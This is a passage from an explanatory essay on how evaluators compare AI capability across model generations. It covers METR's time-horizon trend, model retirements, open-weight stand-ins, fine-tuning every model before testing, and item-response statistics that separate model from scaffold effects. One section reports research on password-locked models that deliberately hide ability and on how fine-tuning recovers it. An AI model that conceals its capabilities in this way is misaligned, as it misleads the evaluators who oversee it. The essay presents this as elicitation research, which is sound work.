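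METR's short tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds and need no tools, made it possible to measure these models. GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of them, davinci-002 (the stand-in for GPT-3) on 65%, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (the stand-in for GPT-3.5) on 95%. Some of the tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so GPT-2's score is probably partly luck. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

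On the longer tasks from the main collection, davinci-002 scored zero and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored about 1%. GPT-3.5 passed almost all tasks of up to 30 seconds and failed almost all tasks of a minute or longer. METR's task set has a gap between those lengths, so GPT-3.5's fitted horizon falls where there is almost no data.

METR's decision to carry over the old estimates for these three models probably did little harm, because all 73 tasks it added in January came from the collection of longer tasks, and the models would probably have failed nearly all of them in the existing scaffold. It is still unknown whether they would do better in a scaffold designed for them. If the GPT-3.5 stand-in could solve even 10% or 20% of the tasks that take a few minutes, its point on the chart would move up and growth since then would look slower.

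The 196-day doubling time thus mixes results from old and new tests. To measure the trend with a single method, testers would need one set-up that suits both GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, but GPT-2 would almost certainly score zero on any task long enough to challenge Opus.

### Models that nobody outside the developer can run

Most leading models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's API, a connection between the developer's servers and other people's programs. Once the developer switches a model off, outsiders can no longer re-test it. OpenAI switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on October 23, 2026, as Batista reported in *Fim de uma era* (2026).

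*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software projects cope with such shutdowns, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, o3-mini and o4-mini for the same date. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models, including 3.5 and 3.7, between October 2025 and April 2026. According to trackers cited in the study, a model now typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

These shutdowns also affect METR's bridge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is already gone. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the October list included the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and any fine-tuned copies customers had made of the listed models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the remaining GPT-4o will leave the API in January 2027. After that, outsiders won't be able to use the developers' own services to rerun at least two of the five bridge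 models.

The same thing happens in biomedicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the papers citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

Testers usually get some warning before a model is shut down. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its Claude 3 models, enough for an evaluation that takes one or two weeks. METR used similar notice periods to run the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks while both were still available. It would be better to run a few older models whenever the testing method changes, without waiting for a shutdown notice.

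A retired model's saved results still have some use. METR's revision left the content of 115 of the original 170 tasks unchanged, so researchers could recalculate every model's horizon on those tasks alone, using the corrected human times. Comparing retired and current models on this common set would remove much of the effect of the changed tasks.

When a model is no longer available, some researchers test its successor instead, as *CARE-MH* did on the developers' advice. This keeps a testing framework usable, but it would distort a trend, because the newer model's score would be plotted at the older model's release date. METR's substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are safer because OpenAI advertises them as equivalent to the originals, though nobody can now check this on METR's tasks.

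Another option is to leave the old score as it is and label it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, keeps a retired model's score permanently and marks it with the version of the test that produced it. Scores are comparable only within a version, and readers can't tell from the leaderboard how much of a score difference between versions comes from the test.

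### What developers have promised

Keeping a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), as quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily internally.

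Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights makes later re-testing possible, but it doesn't give researchers access. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that the company is exploring ways to preserve access once this becomes cheaper. He had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies, but thought that practical access to old models still needed much more work.

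Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. By that standard an old model has little value, because the few researchers who need it for comparison barely affect the usage figures.

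Retesting older models may not require permanent public access. A developer that has kept the weights could load an old model for two weeks a year and either let approved testers run it or run the tests itself. Having the developer run the tests would be awkward for METR, which keeps most of its tasks private. Outsiders would also have to trust that the developer had loaded the right version and served it correctly.

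### Open-weight models as substitutes

Models with downloadable weights can still be tested after their developers retire them. A tester can store a copy, run it in every new scaffold for years, and fine-tune it without the developer's permission. METR has already measured several, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers could use these models as permanent reference points, running them under both the old and new methods each time the method changes.

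Downloadable weights help only if somebody keeps them and can run them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* tested eight model variants through a hosting service and later found that the service had withdrawn four of them about a month after the measurements. One was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. A reviewer with suitable hardware could still download it, but it might not behave the same as the hosted version.

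*CARE-MH* repeated an earlier benchmark and found that three open models behaved differently from before. Its researchers asked the original team where their copies had come from but got no reply. Testers should therefore save the exact files and the software that ran them, because a model's name alone doesn't identify what they tested. METR also has to find hosting companies that run open models correctly and don't keep METR's private tasks.

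The larger difficulty is that an open-weight model and the model it replaces may respond differently to the same scaffold. If an open model from 2023 gains half a doubling from a 2026 scaffold, GPT-4 might have gained more or less, because its developer trained it differently and it was stronger to begin with. The scaffold studies from 2026 found that even models of similar age could respond to the same change in opposite ways.

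Testing several open models from each period would give a better idea of how much the gains vary. Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, date from 2023 and can still be downloaded. If the gains were similar across a dozen models from that year, a forecaster could apply them to GPT-4 with some confidence. If they varied widely, the forecaster would at least know how uncertain the correction is.

Testers could also use open models to measure a trend with no missing scores. They could run every open model from 2023 to 2026 in both old and new scaffolds and calculate the slope with each. Progress among open models may differ from progress among the leading closed ones, but the difference between the two slopes would be direct evidence of how much a change in method can distort a trend over three years. METR's bridge run was too short and too small to provide that evidence.

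## Can fine-tuning every model before the test make generations comparable?

Even when an old model runs in a new scaffold, newer models may still have an advantage because developers have often trained them on material that resembles the tests. A newer model may have practised multiple-choice exams extensively, for example, while an older one has hardly seen any. One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it. On some short question-and-answer benchmarks, this has erased the newer models' lead over older models with the same training compute. It is much harder to do for the long agent tasks in METR's trend.

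### Practice without the test questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It differs from a leak because the model need not have seen any test questions. Qwen's developers included instruction-following examples in the initial training text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of training text by their benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to automate the choice of training text, using a program that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top tenth of the text.

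None of this is cheating, and a model trained on maths may really be better at maths. But it complicates comparisons with older models, which may do badly only because they fail to identify what the test requires.

### Fifty-six models before and after the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with downloadable weights, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report these practices. The main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fitted this regression to the scores on each test:

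A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, r is the score from random guessing, and C is training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C reaches c, then rises at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same training compute.

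That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data for each test. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards the lead was within half a point of zero on both tests. Older models gained far more from the practice, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by double digits.

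This doesn't mean that AI stopped improving in 2023. The regression compares models with equal training compute, and models with more compute still scored higher after the practice. The regression also doesn't account for the cost of running a model. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which had used similar training compute, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

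The estimate for GSM8K is also imprecise. In a variant of the regression, the newer models' estimated lead after practice was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a remaining lead of about 6 points. On MMLU, the standard error was only 0.9 points.

### Checking that practice explains the lead

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving it to only some older models should create a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When they gave both groups further practice, the lead almost disappeared.

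They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense). Testers normally score these by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D and asked for a letter, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from letters to the continuation format removed most of the newer models' lead there. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, which suggests that the lead came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than from leaked questions.

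The same fine-tuning method can still suit some models better than others. The standard settings lowered the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, so the researchers trained those more gently. On MMLU, they also tried five learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and used the best one for each newer model. This moved the newer models from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead, a difference that was still not significant.

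The method also assumes that fine-tuning every model on the same data is enough to make earlier practice irrelevant. If a new model has already seen a million maths problems, giving it and an old model another 600,000 each will make them equally prepared only if the benefit of practice levels off by then. Older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that it did, at least on those tests.

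The results on harder benchmarks were mixed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the models they had already fine-tuned, without preparing new practice data:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 points | 0.2 points or less |
| MuSR (reasoning about long texts) | 1.5 points | about zero |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 points | 1.5 points, not significant |
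| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a maths collection) | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

MMLU Pro questions have ten answer options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. A lead that remains after practice may therefore reflect real progress or just unsuitable practice data.

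### Does equal practice make rankings agree?

If uneven practice distorts scores, benchmarks should disagree about which models are best, because developers prepare for some tests more than others. Equal practice should then bring the rankings closer together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

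Fine-tuning every model before the test raised the average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.52 to 0.76. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks went from agreeing on the order of 76% of pairs of models to 88%, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Before any fine-tuning, the models' ability to predict fresh text ranked them in much the same order as their benchmark scores did after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the order reflects something the models already had, and that fine-tuning did not simply impose it.

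The 61 models included GPT-2, which could not run in METR's agent scaffold, so fine-tuning every model before the test can put very old and fairly recent models on one scale. But nearly all the benchmarks gave models answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues kept only two that required models to write their own answers, partly because such tests were too hard for models like GPT-2. They also dropped six benchmarks with anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models.

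### Practice without worked answers

The choice of practice data can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

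Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a question many times and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model first trains on that one question, which mainly teaches it the format. It then practises on the test's own questions without seeing the correct answers. For each question it writes 32 answers, and training rewards those that match the most common one. To check that models weren't just adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel let them practise on half of MATH500 and found that accuracy was almost the same on the other half.

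Wang and Heckel used this method to compare base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. For one Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters, the published scores of the fine-tuned versions were 27 points above the base model's on average. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned every version before the test, including the base model, the gap nearly vanished. But the published scores came from other teams' papers, so some of the change may be due to differences in testing. Wang and Heckel also capped answers at 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

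DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead even after all the models had been fine-tuned. Its developers had trained it on answers from a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this improved its reasoning in a way that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

Rewarding the most common answer can also fail. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the question with a known answer learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. The method is also unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers doesn't reliably indicate that they are correct. Wang and Heckel left agent tasks to future work.

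### Seeing an ability before it appears

Fine-tuning can also help with models that score no better than guessing. On some tests, scores stay at chance until models reach a certain strength and then start to climb, a pattern researchers call emergence. An old model's chance-level score therefore doesn't show how close it was to having the ability.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models start to climb at a lower strength, and that more fine-tuning examples lower the starting point further. They measured a model's strength by its loss L, the size of its errors in predicting text, which falls as the model improves. They fitted two equations together:

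score = A × max(0, E(D) − L) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which scores start to climb. B is the score before that point, and A sets how steeply scores climb after it. The constants k, a and C (not training compute here) describe how E(D) changes as D grows. To predict when models will show the ability without fine-tuning, the researchers reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

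They fitted the equations using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training, nearly all of them at or close to the guessing level. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks. To see how far ahead the method worked, they repeated the exercise without the strongest copies. The last column below converts the results into time, assuming for illustration that training compute grows fourfold a year:

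| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 6 months |

These ranges are short, and the GSM8K result is somewhat unreliable because one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has made forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for abilities that smaller models already showed.

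They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would start to climb at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't check the prediction.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar shift among their older models. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, MMLU scores rose above guessing at about 23 times less training compute. Models that had all scored at the guessing level now had scores that rose steadily with compute, so a forecaster could fit a trend to them, which the earlier scores did not allow.

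### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

With an ordinary old model, nobody knows how much ability the tester has missed. With a password-locked model, researchers can measure the full ability using the password and compare it with what they recover without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* reports that fine-tuning on good answers usually worked well for recovering hidden ability. For programming and maths, a single worked answer was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered ability on other kinds.

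The quality of the answers mattered more than the number. When trained on a weaker model's answers, the locked model did better than that model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it received. It also fell short at explaining mistakes in code, even with good reference answers, which the researchers think it couldn't imitate well. Without good answers, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability, as long as the researchers could recognise a correct answer and the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

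Fine-tuning helps testers judge how close an old model's score is to its ceiling. If a few hundred good demonstrations barely raise the score, the model probably has little hidden ability of the kind being tested. A small gain is much weaker evidence of this if the demonstrations are poor or unlike anything the model would write itself.

However, these models are a favourable case, because their developers added the lock with a small amount of fine-tuning and a little more may easily undo it. An old model that has never learned to use a command line may have some of the necessary knowledge but be unable to combine it, and a single worked example is unlikely to fix that.

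### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The main objection to fine-tuning before the test is that it may give an old model abilities it never had. The password study defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For example, asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but putting a French dictionary in the prompt isn't. The same idea can be applied to fine-tuning, although the boundary is less clear because every training example may supply a little knowledge.

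The evidence that fine-tuning reveals knowledge models already have is strongest on MMLU. When models didn't have to pick a letter, older ones did about as well as newer ones with the same compute, so the older models seem to have had the knowledge already, and fine-tuning mostly taught them how to take the test.

GSM8K is less clear, because a model that studies 600,000 maths problems may well learn some maths. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that much of the ability can be present beforehand, since one small Llama model rose from a published score of 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500 after practising with only one known answer. But that model had already received extra training on maths questions and answers, and a model without it might not have improved nearly as much. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the development of a new one.

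Testers can get some evidence of whether fine-tuning is teaching a model a new ability by recording its score as they add examples. A large jump after the first few suggests that the model mainly needed to learn the format, while a slow climb over many thousands suggests that it is learning the ability itself. This is only a rough guide, because the locked models in the multiple-choice tests needed hundreds of examples to recover knowledge they certainly had.

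Whether fine-tuning teaches a model new skills can change the estimated trend. In the invented example, a simpler command format and some fine-tuning raised the 2023 model's horizon from 8 to 16 minutes. If these changes only helped the model use its existing skills, 16 minutes is a fair starting point and the doubling time is 9 months. If the whole gain came from new skills that the tester taught it, the starting point should be 8 minutes and the doubling time is 7.2 months.

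Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model before the test measures its "potential", or what it can do after adaptation, and they recommend reporting this alongside the ordinary score. A company that plans to fine-tune a model needs to know its potential, while someone tracking the trend in models as released needs the ordinary score.

### Practice for long agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program can check, but METR's tasks require a model to use tools, notice errors and keep working for hours. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents because they have to combine many skills. Fine-tuning also doesn't show how much a model would gain from better tools or scaffolds, so testers would also need the methods in the previous section.

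Suitable practice data are much harder to find. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a collection of 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents, compared with the 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Demonstrations also take a long time to record. One human solution to each of 100 four-hour tasks would take 400 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded.

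The practice tasks must resemble the test without giving away its answers. The tasks in the command-line collection were checked against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for copied passages, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. Outsiders couldn't run the same check on METR's private tasks.

Testers could save money by fine-tuning the old model on transcripts of a newer model solving the practice tasks. But results from DeepSeek-R1-Distill suggest that training on a stronger model's work can add lasting ability, which would make the old model look better than it was. The old model might also be unable to imitate the transcripts, and would then look worse than it could with more suitable examples.

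Outsiders also can't fine-tune every model. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow it. Outsiders can no longer train retired models either. Fine-tuning also requires more computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them.

Testers can fine-tune open-weight models without the developer's help. They could train open models from 2023 and 2026 on the same few hundred agent demonstrations, run them in the same scaffold, and record how each score changes as the number of demonstrations grows. If the older models caught up after a handful of examples, their original scores probably understated their ability because the models were unfamiliar with agent work. Only the developers could run the full experiment on the closed models that make up most of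 METR's trend.

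## Can statistics separate the model from its scaffold?

Public leaderboards keep a model's scores after its developer withdraws it, and some also record which scaffold each model ran in. If some models ran in more than one scaffold, statisticians can use these records to estimate how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to a score. The estimates depend on an assumption about how the two contributions combine, and leaderboard data provide only a weak test of that assumption.

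### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a statistical model that explains success on each task by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the task. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, is

p = σ(θ − b)

Here p is the chance of passing the task, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's formula. The difference θ − b is the log-odds of success. The chance of passing is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

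A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the recorded passes and failures. Suppose one AI model passes half of a set of easy tasks and another passes half of a set of hard ones. The second model gets the higher ability estimate, as long as other results show which tasks are harder.

METR's time-horizon curve is closely related, but it replaces each task's fitted difficulty with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person, and it gives each AI model its own slope.

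### Adding a term for the scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split ability into two parts:

p = σ(θₘ + θₛ − b)

The researchers split ability into a contribution from the model, θₘ, and one from the scaffold, θₛ. They use public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and GSO (making programs run faster). The same pairing of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do, so the split lets the researchers link the leaderboards.

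An invented example shows how the formula fills a gap. Assume that all the tasks are equally hard:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | not tested |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

The new model's log-odds of success rise from 0 in the old scaffold to 0.85 in the new one, so the new scaffold adds 0.85. The old model starts at −1.39. Adding 0.85 gives −0.54, or a success rate of about 37%.

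This prediction depends on the scale. The new scaffold raised the new model's score by 20 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.4. Adding 20 points to the old model's 20% would give 40%, while multiplying it by 1.4 would give 28%. Log-odds are convenient because adding to them can't push a success rate below zero or above 100%, but that doesn't prove that a scaffold adds the same amount to each model's log-odds.

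Suppose somebody finds a way to run the old model in the new scaffold, and it scores 25%. The new scaffold then adds only 0.29 to the old model's log-odds but 0.85 to the new model's, so no single value of θₛ fits both results. The new scaffold suits the new model better, perhaps because the scaffold relies on skills the old model lacks.

This changes how much of the progress we attribute to the model. Log-odds rose by 2.23 from the old model in the old scaffold to the new model in the new scaffold. The new model leads the old one by 1.39 in the old scaffold, or 62% of that rise, but by 1.95 in the new scaffold, or 87%. An analyst who trusted the predicted 37% would report 62% and would not know that the model's share depends on the scaffold.

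The shortfall could also be luck. If the four results are treated as independent, chance could easily produce the gap between 37% and 25% with 100 tasks in each cell, but would be an unlikely explanation with 500.

The additive formula is closely related to the constant correction for time horizons discussed earlier. If every model's success rate falls with task length at the same slope, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The formula therefore fails where that correction fails, such as when newer models gain more from a larger token budget.

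### How well the additive formula predicts

Ge and colleagues tested whether the formula could fill empty cells. They hid all the results for some pairings of model and scaffold, then predicted them from the results of the same models in other scaffolds and of the same scaffolds with other models.

They measured how often a successful run had received a higher predicted chance than a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1:

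| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on each task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Additive formula | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Separate ability for each pairing, fitted with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive formula performs nearly as well as this kind of model could. However, the score measures how well a method orders the runs, and knowing which tasks are hard is enough to get most of the order right. A method that ignores both the model and the scaffold already scores about 0.85.

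The measure also barely changes with how the two abilities are combined. In a related test on SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.939 when they were added and 0.937 when only the larger was used. It was also 0.939 for a version that let some models respond more strongly than others to a change of scaffold. Models may gain about equally from better scaffolds, or the measure may not be sensitive enough to show the difference.

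A more direct check compares the predicted ability of each pairing with the ability estimated from its full results. For 30 hidden pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 0.79 in log-odds. If the predicted success rate on a task were 37%, an error of that size would put the true rate at 21% or 56%. The old model in the invented example fell short of its prediction by 0.56, less than the average error.

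Running a model and scaffold together on about 10 randomly chosen tasks gave an ability estimate as accurate as the formula's prediction. After about 40 tasks, adding the prediction barely improved the estimate. If an old model is still available, testers should therefore run it on a few dozen tasks in the new scaffold. The formula is most useful when the old model is no longer available.

Ge and colleagues also checked whether the formula recovers the ability of the models themselves. Terminal-Bench's creators had run every model in one scaffold, Terminus 2, and other teams had submitted results from scaffolds they chose. The researchers estimated abilities from the Terminus 2 runs alone and found a correlation of 0.974 with the θₘ values from all the runs.

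This is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The full data included the Terminus 2 runs, so the two sets of estimates are partly based on the same results. The full data covered 38 models in 112 pairings, or about three scaffolds per model, and Ge and colleagues say that having so few scaffolds per model may explain the very high correlation. The estimates could also be moderately biased against older models and still correlate this highly, because the 38 models differ widely in ability.

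Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that models differ far more than scaffolds. Model ability ranges from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apart from RAG, the 72 scaffolds all lie between −1.1 and 1.5. RAG, an early method that retrieves files and pastes them into the prompt, is at −3.0. On these benchmarks, moving from RAG to an ordinary agent scaffold added roughly 2 to 4 units, and further changes of scaffold added much less.

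The values for individual scaffolds are unreliable because 46 of the 72 appear only once. A scaffold that appears once, with a strong model, tends to get a high value, which may partly reflect the model's strength. RAG's value matters especially for old models. If an old model ran only in RAG, its estimated ability is its score plus an allowance for RAG's handicap, so any error in the allowance carries over directly to the ability estimate.

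The formula can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from the data. Ge and colleagues also had to leave out agents that use several models or don't disclose which model they use. They warn that model and scaffold may stop having independent effects as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. This would make the formula less accurate for comparing old and new models.

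### Old and new models need shared scaffolds

New models usually come with new scaffolds, and the additive formula doesn't solve this problem. If the two eras share no models or scaffolds, an analyst could add one unit to every new model's ability and subtract one from every new scaffold's effect without changing any predicted success rate.

Ge and colleagues fit their formula with priors, which are starting assumptions that pull uncertain estimates towards typical values. In a dataset without shared scaffolds, the software would still produce an answer, but the priors would determine the split between models and scaffolds. A reader who saw only the final numbers might not notice.

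Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's requires at least one model or scaffold that connects the two eras. The connection can be indirect, though each step adds error. For example, an old model might share a scaffold with a model from the middle of the period, which shares a different scaffold with a new one.

The estimate is also imprecise when only one model has run in both scaffolds, as the new model has in the invented example. If it attempted 100 tasks in each, the 95% interval around the scaffold's value of 0.85 runs from about 0.27 to 1.43, which corresponds to the new scaffold multiplying the odds of success by 1.3 to 4.2.

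Three filled cells are enough to calculate the model and scaffold effects, but not to check whether they simply add together, because the formula fits any three results perfectly. Only the fourth result can show that the formula is wrong, so a dataset with the minimum overlap gives estimates but no way to test the assumption behind them.

Ge and colleagues did not estimate a trend over time. A forecaster could do so by plotting the models' estimated abilities against their release dates. The slope would show progress in models separately from any improvement in scaffolds. With public leaderboards, the estimates for older models would depend on the few models and scaffolds that appear in both older and newer entries.

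### Linking benchmarks from different years

Benchmarks change over the years as well, so models released far apart often have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect models across years through the benchmarks they share. Their formula uses a model's overall score on each benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

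Another invented example has three models and two benchmarks, with α equal to 1 for both:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | 30% | not tested |
| 2023 model | 80% | 20% |
| 2026 model | not tested | 60% |

The 2023 model is 2.23 units ahead of the 2020 model on the easy benchmark, and the 2026 model is 1.79 units ahead of the 2023 model on the hard one. The 2026 model is therefore about 4.0 units ahead of the 2020 model, although the two were not tested on the same benchmark.

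The formula has no term for elicitation, so any change in the test method affects the estimates of capability and difficulty. Suppose testers used a better scaffold for the 2023 model on the hard benchmark, and the model scored 30% instead of 20%. The 2026 model's lead over the 2023 model would shrink to 1.25 units. The measured progress from the 2020 model to the 2026 model would also fall by 13%, from 4.0 units to 3.5, even though neither model's scores had changed.

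Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The research organisation Epoch AI produced some of the scores by running tests itself with consistent methods. The others came from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model on a benchmark.

The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out the many specialised scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, because a system tuned for one benchmark could get a misleadingly high capability estimate. They also kept only the highest score when a model had scores from several settings.

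Keeping each model's highest score brings the estimate closer to what the model can do, but it may favor new models. A recent model may have scores at several levels of reasoning effort while an old one has only one score, so the recent model has more chances of a high score, even if its scores differ partly by luck.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Under their conversion formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year means that time horizons double about every four months. The agreement between capability and time horizons doesn't rule out a bias from elicitation, because better test methods could have raised both.

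They also found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A formula without a scaffold term can't show whether models or test methods caused the change. The acceleration itself is also uncertain, because when the researchers applied their method to simulated data in which progress was steady, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now combines item response theory with Bayesian statistics to quantify the uncertainty of each estimate. Epoch AI says the index is meant to compare models over periods long enough for scores on single benchmarks to reach their ceiling.

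According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI prepares the scores by rescaling multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and by correcting for faulty questions. An older version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, had errors in 43% of its main problems, so the highest possible score was 57%. A model that scored 30% gets a corrected score of about 53%. Neither step corrects for differences in scaffolds.

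The index also keeps each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. It is therefore closest to an as-released trend, though it somewhat favors models tested in several ways. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the 2025 research with the same title, lists better infrastructure for comparing scores like for like as future work.

### A benchmark with no scaffold

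Researchers can avoid estimating the scaffold's effect by choosing a test that doesn't need a scaffold. Meng and colleagues did this to find out whether models released since September 2024 had improved more on hard tasks than their overall progress would predict.

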